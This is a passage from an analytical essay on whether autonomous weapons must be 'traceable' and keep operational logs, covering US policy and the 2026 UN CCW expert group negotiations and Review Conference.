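West, a law professor and former Canadian armoured officer, would also focus on what happens before an attack. West argues that existing doctrines of command and state responsibility are sufficient, and that commanders who are legally liable for an AI system need predictability, training and discipline to rely on it. That fits Nasu's view that the decision to deploy is what counts. Still, someone has to establish afterwards whether the training took place and whether the weapon behaved as predicted,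 and records would help with both.

The main American rule for these weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a hasty rewrite, and asked how the department would mitigate them if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement (Gallego, 2026). The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan discussed it in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the 2023 wording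 may no longer be in force.

The memorandum does not use the word "traceable". The White House wants AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct it when needed. Monitoring outcomes would probably require a record, but the memorandum does not specify who should keep one or for how long. It also does not mention the 2020 principles. Schiff's Senate bill would hold the department to those principles as they stood on 1 January 2025, so the department could not quietly weaken them.

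Congress may go further than the Pentagon. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require records of target selection data and logic, along with an incident repository. The committee's Republican majority accepted this text, although it came largely from Democratic senators and the draft otherwise supports wider use of autonomous weapons. This is good evidence that legislators who want these weapons do not think keeping records would make them unusable. The House version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Congress was still debating the bill in early December 2026.

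### Should some weapons be exempt from traceability?

Some academics think that even the NATO principle could be too demanding if states applied it strictly. They consider traceability and explainability desirable but not always necessary, and would accept that for some algorithms the appropriate level of understanding is zero. Their main argument is that if a neural network that nobody can explain recognises targets more accurately than a simpler program, insisting on the simpler, explainable program could kill civilians. They add that explanations of how a weapon works could leak and help an enemy, so it may be safer never to produce them. They also expect soldiers to trust a system that is consistently right even if nobody can explain it, as doctors do with some diagnostic software.

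The accuracy argument is a fair objection to banning opaque algorithms, but it has little force against recorders. Storing the image, the software version and the score does not require a less accurate network, and these records are enough to connect an output with the input that produced it. Explanations also have practical value, not just the intellectual value assumed in the argument. An engineer who discovers that a network reacts to equipment on a vehicle's roof can correct the fault before the next flight.

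Trust based on past success also depends on records. Soldiers can see that a munition hit something, but without images they may never learn that a supposed launcher was an ambulance. The objection about leaks is stronger, but it supports protecting the analysis and restricting access to it more than having no log.

### When the state holds the only copy

The fourth premise of the case for recorders was that the record will reach someone able and willing to act on it. Even if engineers solve every security and transmission problem, the log usually ends up with the state whose forces made the attack. Acting on it may require that state to prosecute its own officers, pay compensation or admit that a weapon it exports is defective. After the ambulance strike, the state might publish the log the same day if it showed that the enemy had broadcast false navigation signals, but could classify it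 if it showed that the commander had known about the field hospital. Outsiders would then see mostly the logs that cleared the attacker.

A second copy outside the unit's chain of command would make this harder, especially if a court or an independent inspector held it. Kelly's Senate bill would at least move incident reports from the unit to a central repository, although the defence secretary would run it.

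International courts may not penalise a state for withholding military records. In 1946 mines damaged two British destroyers in the Corfu Channel, off Albania, and Britain took Albania to the International Court of Justice. Albania replied that the ships' passage had violated its sovereignty. When the Court asked for the naval orders governing the passage, Britain withheld them on grounds of naval secrecy. In its 1949 judgment the Court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves supported, and it ruled that the passage had not violated Albania's sovereignty.

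## Traceability in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

An international rule could require states to keep a log and show it to someone outside the military that carried out the attack. States have come closest to discussing such a rule in the GGE. All 128 parties to the CCW may take part, and observers such as the ICRC, universities and campaign groups may speak but have no say in decisions. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block a sentence that all the others want.

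### From the 2019 principles to the rolling text

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the talks to 2013, when the parties agreed to convene informal meetings of experts. In 2019 they adopted eleven guiding principles. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, since accountability "cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control.

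The first principle rules out blaming the weapon, but it does not help investigators identify the person responsible. A state can endorse it without keeping any records.

The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists six versions and partial revisions between November 2024 and September 2025. An earlier version required the weapons' effects to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable".

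The draft of 18 December 2025 omitted that phrase. It kept the "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, so states would still have had to investigate, but the weapon would not have had to leave anything for them to examine. The wording was provisional, and the GGE on LAWS recorded that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus".

*GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that In den Bosch explained the December changes to observers in an online meeting on 28 January. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots pressed for traceability to return in early 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two more drafts before the final session, dated 5 June and 7 July.

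### The debate of 2 September 2026

By the third day of the final session, the concept had reappeared in paragraph 40(c) of the draft report. Paragraph 40 was about ensuring that people understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Its other parts dealt with testing and training.

The United Nations (2026) publishes automatic transcripts of the formal meetings, but these are not official records. In the transcript for 2 September, Mexico welcomed the introduction of predictability, explainability and traceability as a foundation for meaningful human control and accountability. Peru wanted the text to mention traceability and explainability, and Spain called them "cornerstones" of compliance with IHL. Panama thought a very large number of states wanted to keep 40(c) unchanged.

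Other states accepted the ideas but wanted to soften them. Australia, Singapore and Japan supported inserting "adequately" or "sufficiently", which France had also proposed. Australia explained that a system should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and ensure that its effects comply with IHL. That test is sensible for a commander deciding whether to launch, but it is harder to apply to traceability, which is useful mainly after the attack, when nobody can change the decision.

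The United Kingdom questioned what "traceable" means. Its delegate noted that none of the terms has a distinct legal meaning. In technical usage, the delegate said, traceability refers to reconstructing the system's life cycle, the origin and handling of its data, and the logic behind its outputs, and is "generally not about tracing a weapon system back to an accountable decision maker". Because the delegation considered traceability closely related to explainability, it suggested that the text refer only to explainability. It did not object to keeping traceability if the text linked the two.

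The British account of how "traceable" is used is largely correct. The American, NATO and multilateral commitments on military AI also concern methods, data sources and documentation, and do not mention finding the officer responsible. But this does not justify the proposal to delete the word. Deletion would remove a separate requirement, because a general explanation of how the software works does not recover what its camera saw on a particular afternoon. Engineers may also reproduce an error that they cannot explain, as in the bus example.

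Britain had told the GGE in 2018 that there should be an auditable trail of the people who took the decisions. The two statements are compatible, because a state can want such a trail and still think "traceable" is the wrong word for it. But the text would then need a separate sentence about people, which the British delegate did not propose on 2 September.

### The proposal to retain operational logs

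The most specific proposal came from an observer, Utrecht University, whose delegate also spoke for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security. The delegate agreed that states were right to worry about what the four terms mean. The delegate suggested writing what each term requires into the parts of the text where it would have a practical effect, rather than listing the terms as labels in one paragraph.

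On this analysis, the draft already covered predictability by prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate. Its paragraphs on testing and on biased data dealt with reliability, and those on understanding a weapon's capabilities and limits dealt with explainability. Traceability was the concept "least represented in the document".

The delegate proposed to fill the gap in paragraph 47, which covers internal mechanisms for investigation and reporting. Under the proposal, states "should retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to retrace and review how the weapon had functioned. This would preserve the substance of 40(c) even if states could not agree on 40(c) itself.

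Moving the idea to paragraph 47 was an improvement because it connected the record to the investigators who would use it. But the word "should" made it only a recommendation, and the state would keep the records for its own use. The sentence set no minimum contents or retention period, and it did not require the records to name anyone. SIPRI's researchers had gone further by proposing separate logs of who decided what, and when.

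Panama and Japan, the only states to speak after Utrecht that afternoon, did not respond to the proposal. An observer cannot block consensus to get its sentence included, so Utrecht needed a state to take up the proposal.

### The revised draft of 3 September

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft the next morning. It omitted the old paragraph 34, under which states were not to make, buy, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, so 40(c) became 39(c). The revised text kept "traceable" but not "explainable", the reverse of what the United Kingdom had suggested.

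Chile recorded its concern about the loss but was ready to join the consensus, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the retention of traceability and saw no reason to remove explainability, which it considered essential for people to understand these systems well enough to control them.

Nottingham University's delegate also objected to the omission and offered definitions of all four terms. Traceability would mean "recording, retaining, and reconstructing inputs, outputs, and behaviors" of the weapon, while explainability would mean understanding them. The delegate wanted traceability listed first because the existing list did not follow the order in which engineers implement these properties.

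Nottingham's definition would have considerably changed the clause's effect. Engineers can call a system traceable because they documented its training data, but under this definition they would also have to record the weapon's inputs and actions and keep those records. The definition also addresses the British complaint about clarity while keeping the word.

Later that day the states went through the draft paragraph by paragraph. The United States had a "more fundamental concern" with the terminology of 39(c) and preferred to delete it, though it was willing to keep working on the concepts. It also wanted the surrounding paragraphs to state their purpose, which in its view was compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable", because it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Turkey asked for a qualifier on "predictable", because no one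 can guarantee absolute predictability in a system that learns.

Pakistan gave the most direct defence of traceability. Its delegate could not see "how accountability can be ensured without the notion of traceability", and was open to any qualifier that would help. Ireland, Panama, Austria, Switzerland, Belgium and Peru also opposed deleting the paragraph. Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could develop them. Peru warned that if others reopened the paragraph to delete terms, it would ask to restore "explainable".

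Israel's point about standards is fair, and Utrecht had conceded it the day before. But states can define an unclear term instead of deleting it, and two definitions were available by then. Pakistan's argument also has a weakness, because Pakistan assumed that "traceable" leads to accountability. The United Kingdom had told the group on 2 September that the term generally does not concern finding an accountable person, so states could have agreed to keep the word while expecting different things from it.

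With six delegations still waiting to speak, the Chair set the paragraph aside for further work.

### Weaker wording on investigations

The paragraph on internal mechanisms, now number 46, had changed too. The United Kingdom noticed that the references to investigation, reporting and appropriate action were gone, which left the mechanisms' purpose unclear. It suggested the words "for addressing incidents". A state can address an incident by compensating a family or updating software, without finding out who was at fault.

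States also disagreed about the draft's use of the verb "must". The United States proposed "need to", because it did not regard these mechanisms as an existing legal obligation, and the United Kingdom and South Korea agreed. Panama wanted to keep "must" to guarantee accountability. Russia preferred "are encouraged to", because these were national measures, and would not accept "need to" when the Chair was about to suggest it as a compromise. Ukraine had taken the opposite view the previous day, arguing that the duties to suppress and investigate violations reflect customary law and are not purely a state's internal affair.

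Turkey sought to narrow the adjacent duty to prevent and suppress violations so that it would cover the use of these weapons only on a state's own territory, not wherever the state has jurisdiction. This would apparently exclude most attacks that a state's forces make abroad, which are the hardest for outsiders to investigate.

Even the wording inherited from 2019 caused difficulty. Russia proposed that neither "responsibility" nor "accountability" could be transferred to machines. The United States asked for time to reflect because delegations disagreed on what accountability means. Some treated it as another word for responsibility, while others took it to mean holding people to account after they break a rule, which is the meaning under which a log is more useful.

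### The report adopted on 4 September

The group adopted its report by consensus on the evening of 4 September, after further informal consultations. UNODA lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The United Nations transcript of the public debate ends when the Chair suspends the meeting so that states can finish the text in another room. It therefore does not show whether 39(c) kept the word "traceable", and if so with which qualifier, or whether the group added a duty to keep records.

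On 3 September, Switzerland had pointed out that paragraph 39 used "should", so if the word survived in the same place, it was probably part of a recommendation. No state had proposed Utrecht's sentence when the group discussed the mechanisms for incidents that day. Turkey, which also had a reservation about proprietary technology, declared shortly before the adoption that the elements create no new legal obligations and that "must" reflects only duties a state already has. On that reading, even a firmly worded clause on records would not bind a state that had no such duty already.

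In den Bosch, the Chair, summarised the result the following week for the committee preparing the CCW's Review Conference, where the parties decide on future work. According to the United Nations transcript, the elements include measures on responsibility and accountability, and risk-reduction measures based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. He mentioned neither traceability nor records. His summary was too general for the omission to prove anything, but the omission suggests that he did not regard either as a main achievement.

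Austria regretted that states had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

### A traceable system and a log of each attack

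Whatever the final wording, the debate showed that a text can call for traceable weapons without requiring states to log what the weapons do. The proposed versions differed in how close they came to requiring such logs.

| Wording | Would each attack need a log? | Would the log identify people? |
|---|---|---|
| "Traceable", undefined | Unclear | Unclear |
| "Traceable" on the British reading | Probably, to reconstruct the weapon's outputs | Not necessarily |
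| Nottingham's definition | Yes, of inputs, outputs and behaviour | Only if operators' commands, with names, count as inputs |
| Utrecht's sentence | Yes, as a recommendation | Only if the state chose to include names |

A state that took the British reading seriously would have to log attacks as well as document development, because an engineer can't reconstruct the logic behind a particular output without the input that produced it. For a loitering munition, that input is the images from its last seconds of flight. A less conscientious state could offer only design documents and test results, and other states would have little ground for complaint because traceability is undefined.

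None of these versions would give anyone outside the state a right to read the record. Nor do they require a tamper-evident log or a copy held elsewhere. They would help an army that wants to investigate itself, but an unwilling army could keep perfect logs without ever reading them.

The report's definition of the weapons also makes a duty to keep logs harder to draft. Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) quotes it as covering "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari argues that the new phrase could include a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, another confirms it and a third unit fires, with the roles changing as circumstances change. The Chair thought the new phrase meant the same as the old one.

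If Sari is right, a recorder on the munition would miss much of what investigators need. The error might lie in a radar reading from a ship 40 kilometres away, or in software at a headquarters that passed the reading on. A useful rule would have to require every part of the network to log what it sent and received, with synchronized clocks so that investigators could put the entries in order. Under the wording "States should retain records", each state would decide whether to do any of this.

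There is a reasonable case for keeping the traceability requirement general. Drones that return to base can deliver much fuller logs than munitions that destroy themselves, so one detailed rule would not suit both. Technical requirements would also become outdated quickly. A general word also has a better chance of surviving than a list of data fields in a body that works by consensus, which is roughly why Ireland wanted to save the concepts for its successors.

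The argument justifies leaving out file formats and storage times, but not the duty to keep records, since "keep a record of each attack as far as practicable, including who authorised it" is hardly more technical than "traceable". The US Senate bills state such a duty in ordinary language, and one of them allows for lost links and destroyed munitions in a single phrase. The US delegation in Geneva was trying to delete "traceable", a weaker and undefined term, while a Senate committee's draft would require records of how weapons select their targets.

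### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE had left the Seventh Review Conference to decide whether to endorse the elements and how to continue the work. Many states wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the CCW, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

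Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference. The conference ended on the morning of Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate, because Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Experts have two years to draft the text (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

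In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, Ziegler (2026) stressed that diplomats could not agree on a specific mandate for a legally binding ban. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement" that would prolong the discussions for years. That judgement is harsh, since the states committed to drawing up an instrument, whereas the GGE's previous mandate covered only elements of one. But Løvold notes that the instrument's content is unclear and its legal status unsettled, and that a later meeting could still delay its adoption as a binding protocol.

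The experts can still write a duty to keep logs into the instrument, but they will work under the same consensus rule that let two states put the word "traceable" in doubt. If the instrument is non-binding, the states that objected in September may tolerate more specific language, because they could ignore it with fewer consequences. A duty to keep logs would have more force in a binding protocol, which would give those states a stronger reason to resist it. In either case, a government will have to propose the sentence that Utrecht University drafted, or write a better one that also covers the people who gave the orders.
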